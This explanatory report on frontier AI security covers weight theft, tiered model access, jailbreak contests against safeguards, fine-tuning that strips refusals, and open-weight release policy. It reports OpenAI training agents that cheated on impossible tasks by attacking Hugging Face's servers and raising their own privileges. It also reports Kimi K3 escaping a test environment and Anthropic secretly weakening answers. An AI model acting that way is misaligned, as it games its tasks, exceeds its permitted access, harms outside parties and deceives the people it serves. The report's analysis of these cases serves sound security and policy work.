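OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 attack while OpenAI was running them on training and testing tasks in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat, such as finding the answers on another company's server. The attack wasn't a theft of model weights by an outsider.

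Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models it hosts, though it hadn't finished its assessment when it published the disclosure. Many developers download models from the site, so an attacker who could alter those models might do great harm without stealing anything.

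The incident shows that OpenAI's barriers failed to contain a large group of its own agents, and a barrier that lets agents out may also let data out. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes a separate incident that bears more directly on weights. OpenAI's agents gave themselves greater privileges in software on the company's systems and attacked its internal networks more than once. The agents were already inside the defences that keep outsiders away. There is no report that they took weights, but an agent that can raise its own privileges is the kind of insider that weight security has to stop.

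Outsiders know less about this second incident. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, had six days with limited records, which did not cover the period of the attacks on OpenAI's own networks. OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's.

### Why does the required level keep rising?

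AI that is good at hacking lets attackers do more with the same money and staff, so a defence that hasn't changed since 2024 may no longer stop the attackers it was designed for.

Cost limits the strongest attackers. Ladish argues that advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully. Finding a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about can cost millions of dollars, and using the flaw risks revealing it. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, states can attack more targets and criminals can afford attacks that were once too expensive for them.

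Suppose that one serious attempt to steal a developer's model weights requires $5 million worth of previously unknown software flaws and has a 5% chance of success. A state willing to spend $10 million can make two attempts, while a gang with $1 million can't make any. If AI cut the cost to $500,000, the gang could make two attempts and the state twenty.

| Attacker | Attempts before | Chance of theft before | Attempts after | Chance of theft after |
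|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang with $1 million | 0 | 0% | 2 | 10% |
| State with $10 million | 2 | 10% | 20 | 64% |

In this invented example, the gang becomes as dangerous as the state used to be, even though the developer's defences are as strong as before. The developer would have to improve them to keep the risk the same.

The pace of this change is uncertain, but public figures suggest it is fast. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. Doubling every four months means an eightfold rise in a year, compared with slightly less than threefold at the earlier pace. The post adds that the UK AI Security Institute's findings support the view that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mark rapid progress in hacking without human help. Benchmark scores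 don't translate directly into successful thefts, since a real company has staff who watch for intruders and respond. But a developer that needs two or three years to build SL5 facilities has to plan for the attackers it will face when they are finished.

The post also says the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that takes a week to install a fix would have finished months before the typical attack in 2022, but would be exposed for more than six days in 2026.

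Cathedral's intrusion looks like a small experiment on the same question, since agents succeeded where people had failed. But it is only one case, and what the people learned in the first few days may have helped the agents. In *AI #192*, thezvi notes that most of the important recent break-ins did little damage because testers and well-meaning hackers carried them out. He expects this luck to end.

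Better hacking weakens some defences more than others. A model may help a spy write a persuasive message, but it is much less help in getting past armed guards. Physical limits on outgoing data hold up best, because an attacker's programming skill doesn't increase how much data a slow cable can carry. This is an argument for putting more of the protection into hardware and buildings as models improve, even though these take time to prepare.

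### Can defenders keep up with the same models?

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the July attack largely with its own AI, and OpenAI used its internal models to identify the engineer it suspects of planting the recorder. A leading developer can also use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone outside has access to that model.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, according to CBS News. When Hugging Face tried to use Claude to examine the attack, the model's safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

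These advantages depend on defenders being able to fix the flaws they find. A developer can fix its own code the same day but must wait for its suppliers to fix theirs, and Cathedral got in through suppliers' software. Defenders can also spot an intruder too late to prevent harm. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access on the same day. By then the agents had read salaries and meeting transcripts.

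A same-day response might be fast enough to stop the theft of weights. If copying the file takes nine days, as in the earlier example of a 10-megabit link, a developer that notices within hours can stop it before the thief has much of the model. But this works only if monitoring detects the copying and the intruder can't switch off the bandwidth limit, and a more capable attacking model makes both harder to guarantee.

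## How much does danger change with who may query a model?

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure must still decide who may use the model and for what. In 2022 Shevlane argued for structured access, a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI applied this idea to their strongest models by giving different users access to different capabilities.

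### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models, they have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September and also have identical weights, according to their own *System Card* (2026).

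The extra safeguards are mainly classifiers. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

The difference is large where the classifiers act. In one test, the models had to turn known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its classifiers pass such requests to Opus 4.8, so its users should get roughly the lower success rate. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so neither figure is the chance of breaking into a real computer.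 Anthropic published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5 and instead inferred them from how reliably the classifiers fired. In another test, they fired in 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average.

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5, without safeguards, on simulated company networks. The model completed one of the simulated attacks from start to finish in six of ten attempts, but never did so on a similar network with some basic defences. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly secured business networks once it had a way in. The simulations had no staff to respond to the intrusion.

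In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The model could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and make those teams more likely to succeed. Anthropic thought the model still could not replace a world-leading specialist in most areas, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

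Part of the evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests that the model may substitute for some specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams and none worked without the model.

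### Who gets the stronger versions?

Anthropic had been stricter with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. In April 2026 it gave that model only to security teams and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and two months later it made its first attempt with Fable 5.

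OpenAI runs a programme for vetted defenders called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI made two models for it. It fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to be better at security work and have fewer restrictions, and trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less. The news site Claw Times describes a middle level of access, in which verified defenders use ordinary GPT-5.5 with safeguards adjusted for work such as analysing malware. Unlike Mythos 5, the two Cyber models have separate weights from the public models, so OpenAI has more sets of weights to protect.

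OpenAI similarly divided access to the abilities of its later model Astra. It said in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to offer looser cyber safeguards through another programme, Daybreak, and to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and that it had told the government who the partners were. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20 partners. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

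| Model | What the public got | What selected users got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing | The model, for defensive security work |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering sensitive requests | Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Adjusted safeguards, or GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing until July 2026 | An early preview |
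| GPT-6 Astra | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests | Fuller cyber abilities |

### The parts of an access scheme

A developer that wants to treat users differently has to be able to tell them apart. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

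Vetters check who people are, then what they do and whether they need the ability they are requesting. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the ones against hacking. This is better than ranking users on a single scale of trust, because a criminal who takes over a biologist's account still can't use it to plan a cyberattack.

Classifiers then filter requests. For hacking, Anthropic uses two in sequence. A simple one monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second, more capable model, which helps determine whether to block it.

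Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It tries to block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and to allow ordinary work, such as repairing known flaws. The two groups in between are low-risk tasks and high-risk ones, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. A professional tester and a criminal may send the same high-risk request, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic blocks these requests for ordinary users until it has better ways to identify legitimate ones. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

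Logs can reveal attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier can miss when it checks a single conversation. Anthropic requires 30 days of records for all use of its Mythos-class models, including by business customers. It can search these records for such attacks and withdraw access from the people responsible. It says that it won't train models on the records and that it logs every time an employee looks at them.

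### How hard are the safeguards to break?

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards in several ways before release. It counted universal jailbreaks separately from task-specific ones, which unlock only one task.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
| Private contest, 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
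| An AI agent that attacks the safeguards | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| An outside partner using 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some blocked answers within hours; some multi-step tasks after about two more days |

The public contest is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic's launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and only the private contest used Fable 5 itself. Public participants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

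The institute's testers did far better in much less time, so the attackers' skill may matter more than the number of attempts. The testers could not yet complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working when Anthropic released the model. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt one attack to the launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a modest claim because the model will be on sale for months.

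Limits on each account slow such attacks. At the public contest's rate of one narrow success for every 50,000 attempts, a person limited to 100 attempts a day would need about 500 days on average. Somebody with 50 accounts would need only 10 days, so the limit depends on identity checks that stop people from opening many accounts.

The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Its later system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

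Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its top level is "critical". The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they lacked gets the lowest rating. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but the same behaviour can get a lower rating just because other companies have released models that do it too.

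### Staff who bypass the scheme

All these controls apply to customers, but some employees and contractors use models with fewer restrictions or none, often for good reasons. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in many of its weapons tests, and some of the people who tested it were outside experts.

Even a very trustworthy workforce adds some risk. If 500 people can use an unguarded model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding to misuse it each year, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 5%. If a person who misuses the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the first worked example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, equal to the whole tolerance. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should limit even trusted staff to the abilities their work requires.

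Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI can automate research have controls that bind even the chief executive. Such a company would probably need to adopt a usage policy for its own staff and enforce it with monitoring, restrictions or strict separation between teams. The controls would also have to cover internal tools with weaker safeguards than the product, and unauthorized changes to models.

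Including the chief executive makes sense because they may be able to order someone to switch off a classifier. An ordinary approval system won't help if the chief executive can replace everyone who refuses, so the control would have to depend on someone they can't easily overrule, such as an outside body.

### Can vetting and monitoring fail?

Vetting can fail even if every approved organisation is honest, because somebody may steal a login or misuse a contractor's access, as happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The risk grows with the number of partners, which is a reason to expand access slowly. If each partner has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 10% with 20 partners and about 63% with 200.

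The developer can close an intruder's account only after someone notices the intrusion. Noticing it is difficult when the model's legitimate users also routinely write attack code.

An attacker could also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic tested for this with the AI agent that completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5. The agent could break a task into smaller pieces and start again after a block. The model itself sometimes notices the pattern. In a test about running a network of fake accounts, a simulated user asked for one component at a time, and Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

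These defences work best when all the requests go to one company. An attacker could send some to Anthropic, some to OpenAI and the rest to a model running at home, and no company would have a record of the whole project. Companies could share information about suspicious users, but then a customer's private questions would reach more people. The attacker would still need to know how to divide the work and put the answers together, so this method helps experts more than novices.

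### Who is shut out, and who decides?

The figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about hacking or viruses. The restrictions may affect almost everything a security tester or virologist wants to do. Fable 5 blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than it would like so that it could release the model sooner.

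Anthropic has since loosened some rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws, and its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which scans their software with Mythos 5.1 and suggests repairs for a person to check. This is a promising compromise because customers get a defensive use of the strongest model but can't ask it for anything else. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may still have neither an Enterprise plan nor the time for vetting.

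With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Attackers would value these flaws most, but defenders are also least able to find them by other means. Whether the block does more good than harm depends on how quickly vetted defenders find and fix the same flaws for everyone else.

Companies also have their own interests in deciding who gets which abilities. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had it give weakened answers to some questions about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rivals that might lack adequate safeguards, but the policy also protected its business. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after heavy criticism.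 Opus 4.8 now answers these questions instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

Letting governments decide who gets access doesn't automatically make the decision fairer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they couldn't share how the White House was choosing customers. After the restriction ended, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had never needed permission. If so, the companies were following unwritten rules that rejected customers could not challenge.

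The government may not have treated the companies equally either. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber met far less resistance than Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, while Anthropic reported 83.8% for Mythos 5. The difference in treatment may have been justified, since OpenAI offered its model to defenders while Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale.

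Both companies want a more predictable system. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Sol arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default", and Anthropic called for a transparent process, written into law and applied equally to all leading developers. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of the complaint about fairness. Some users would still have abilities that others lack, because any scheme that restricts access has that effect.

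### How far can access control raise the ceiling?

The table below gives the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe given access, using the earlier formula and its tolerance of 0.1% a year. It assumes that theft and bypass are the only routes to access and that their chances are small enough to add.

| Chance of theft | Limit if bypass is 10% | Limit if bypass is 0.5% | Limit with no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
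| 30% | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 20% |

When model weights are unlikely to be stolen, cutting the chance of an access-control bypass from 10% to 0.5% lets the developer offer a model about ten times as dangerous. When the chance of theft is 30%, the same improvement allows a model less than a third more dangerous. Access control therefore most helps developers that have already secured their weights.

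Anthropic's assessment suggests that it hasn't fully reached that position. It wrote in June 2026 that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though Anthropic didn't believe such states were prioritizing an attempt. Its safeguards on Fable 5 could still help against people who can't steal a model.

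If the weights stay secure, the gain from access control also depends on how quickly an attacker can use a bypass. Anthropic needed just over two weeks to repair a bypass that Amazon reported. A biological weapons project that takes many months would lose the model's help after two weeks, although it could keep the answers it already had. A hacker might find and exploit a flaw within days. For the same chance of a bypass, access control can therefore raise the safe level of capability further for biology than for hacking, where the classifiers have to stop the first dangerous request.

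## What changes when outsiders can fine-tune a model or download its weights?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access schemes limit who may use a model, but they are mostly designed for customers who use it as the developer trained it. Someone who can train the model further can change what it refuses and what it knows. The developer then has to assess what a determined user could turn the model into, which may be far more dangerous than the version it sells.

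### How does further training make a model more dangerous?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous. It can train the model to stop refusing, or it can make the model better at a dangerous task, such as hacking. The second can happen without bad intent, because training that improves a model's general science or security skills also gives it abilities that an attacker can use.

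Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them on top of knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. They report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Even if a defence holds for thousands of steps, an attack of that length may take only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

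Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to train one, because they can download one that a skilled person has already modified. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that by September 2025, Hugging Face hosted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can read a customer's examples before training on them, but the customer could still weaken the model's safeguards, perhaps unintentionally, with examples that no screener would reject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, one of the strongest existing protections quickly stopped working. Testing the fine-tuned model is a better check, and if the test misses something, the developer can still withdraw the model later. The developer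 can do none of this when someone trains downloaded weights.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could train the model up to the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

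Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still answered difficult science questions as well as before. They then trained one version on biology, with practice in searching the web, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

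The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The table gives the results for the specially trained versions of gpt-oss.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
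| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web search |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

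Testing only the released version of a model can mislead. On questions about biological threats that required long answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%, but it was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training on hacking achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising ideas. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network,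 but would matter much less to someone privately searching published code for flaws.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company released it.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same training. The study may still understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

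The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because Wallace and colleagues ran the biology tests on a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the released o3. If o3's safeguards stop most people from getting these capabilities, publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model still gives those people capabilities they didn't have.

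Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by training it for misuse.

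### Can a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If further training can recover whatever a developer suppresses, the developer could try never teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model.

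The team took a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on biological topics related to weapons. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the strictest model, the team removed all the flagged documents. For a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and the team put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

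The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the target topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those topics, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could withstand.

Training for 10,000 steps still takes little computing. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the greater obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But if someone assembles one and shares it, or shares the retrained model, the next attacker pays almost nothing.

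Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When the team gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a second protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find the passage, the attacker could read it directly, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker where the difficult part is understanding and combining scattered technical sources.

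OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had no such cut. This need not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all of that text, because halving it leaves plenty to learn from. Their evidence is limited, however, because their models were much weaker than leading ones and their tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to guide somebody through laboratory work.

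Claims that a defence resists tampering need outside testing. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers break the best of them in only several hundred. TamperBench provides a common set of tests for comparing defences and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

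In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model to limit its hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the text and the practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, though nobody had independently verified the figures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, and Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that it came within a few points of Anthropic's restricted model on an important cyber benchmark.

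O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, such as details about a virus. That may explain the small effect here, because a model can get much of its hacking ability from ordinary programming data, which Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep. The score of 81.0% is also for the model as Moonshot trained it, and a user with the weights could train it further on the kind of data that Moonshot left out.

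### Why does open release put the ceiling at its lowest?

In the earlier formula, publishing the weights raises the chance of unguarded access to 100% for every class of actor. With the worked example's tolerance of 0.1% a year, an open-weight model is acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe given access is no more than 0.1%. The less dangerous model in that example had a 2% chance, which is 20 times the tolerance. The risk from publishing it would be even higher, because the 2% was for a single actor with access, and publication would give access to many.

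The developer's judgement also has to hold for as long as copies of the model circulate. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and it still circulates widely although its original host removed it. A similar discovery about a language model might come years after publication. Training methods and tools also improve, so a model that nobody could make dangerous at release may become dangerous later without any change to the published file.

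People already misuse open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike researchers found hackers using a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals find such models useful, but it doesn't show how much damage the model added, because the hackers might have carried out the same attacks with other tools.

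Open release also leaves a developer unable to shut down every copy of a model that causes harm through its own actions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could shut them down and suspend training. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, although it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. If copies of an open Moonshot model did the same on thousands of private computers, the company could not switch them off.

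Some of the opposition to open weights concerns who releases them. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems, and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. This argument is partly about competition between states, and that concern would remain even if every open model were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

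### What do people gain from open weights?

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, released its filtered models so that others could look for hidden knowledge or try stronger attacks. Özcan and colleagues add that open models give start-ups, teachers and governments access to tools that a few companies would otherwise control. They are often cheaper than closed models, and a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier.

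Supporters also argue that openness makes society more resilient. In the July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies accepted that open models carry real risks but urged policymakers not to ban them, CBS News reports. They argued that open models let more people find and repair flaws. Moonshot makes a similar point about older software that attracts little attention from security experts. Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate the July attack supports this argument.

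Developers can get some of these benefits without publishing their most capable weights. Researchers could study a closed model on the developer's machines, though the developer could withdraw access and may not welcome research that makes its product look bad. Many questions about safeguards don't require the strongest model. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, were weaker than other open models of their size. The argument about resilience is also weaker for biology, where repairs are slow.

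The remaining argument is that a new release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what available models already pose, when similar models are already available. This argument was central to OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss. It is a good reason to publish a model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download, because withholding it would deprive people of a useful model and protect almost nobody.

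However, a series of releases can be dangerous even if each one adds little. If every new open model is 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases multiply the danger by about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. They expected even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

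### How do developers decide what to publish?

In December 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or kept the results private.

A year later, DeepSeek published a policy with conditions for releasing weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and that DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each area. The table follows *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

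| Level | How the model compares with others | Rule for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must compare the model with its red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails and give explicit approval; it should consider a staged release |
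| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless it can document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

The policy is a clear improvement on releasing a model without any reported tests. Testing without guardrails is closer to how people will use the downloaded file, though neither account mentions training the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. At L2 and L3, the red lines could stop a series of small steps from going too far, if DeepSeek keeps them fixed. L1 has no such protection, so if another company published a model that crossed the red lines, DeepSeek could apparently publish a slightly weaker one without checking it against them.

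Other Chinese developers have focused their restrictions on hacking. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, according to Ding and Anderson. These decisions followed a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do without that pressure.

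Developers also have options between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends combining responsible openness with investment in technical safeguards and societal preparedness, and it discusses releasing models in tiers. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, the Chinese developer Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems.

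A delay like this gives defenders time to fix software before attackers can run the model without restrictions. It doesn't make the model harder to retrain, and a few weeks would do little to protect against biological weapons.

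## Can a rival gain the capability without stealing the weights?

A rival can gain the same capability without stealing the weights by training its own model on the protected model's answers, learning the methods used to build it, or catching up through its own research. These routes limit how long weight security can keep a dangerous capability rare.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The rival sends the teacher many prompts through the ordinary service and stores the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer token by token, as a language model learns from any other text. Answers that include reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its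 attempts, and the rival can use those grades to train the student through reinforcement learning.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

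| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it was after |
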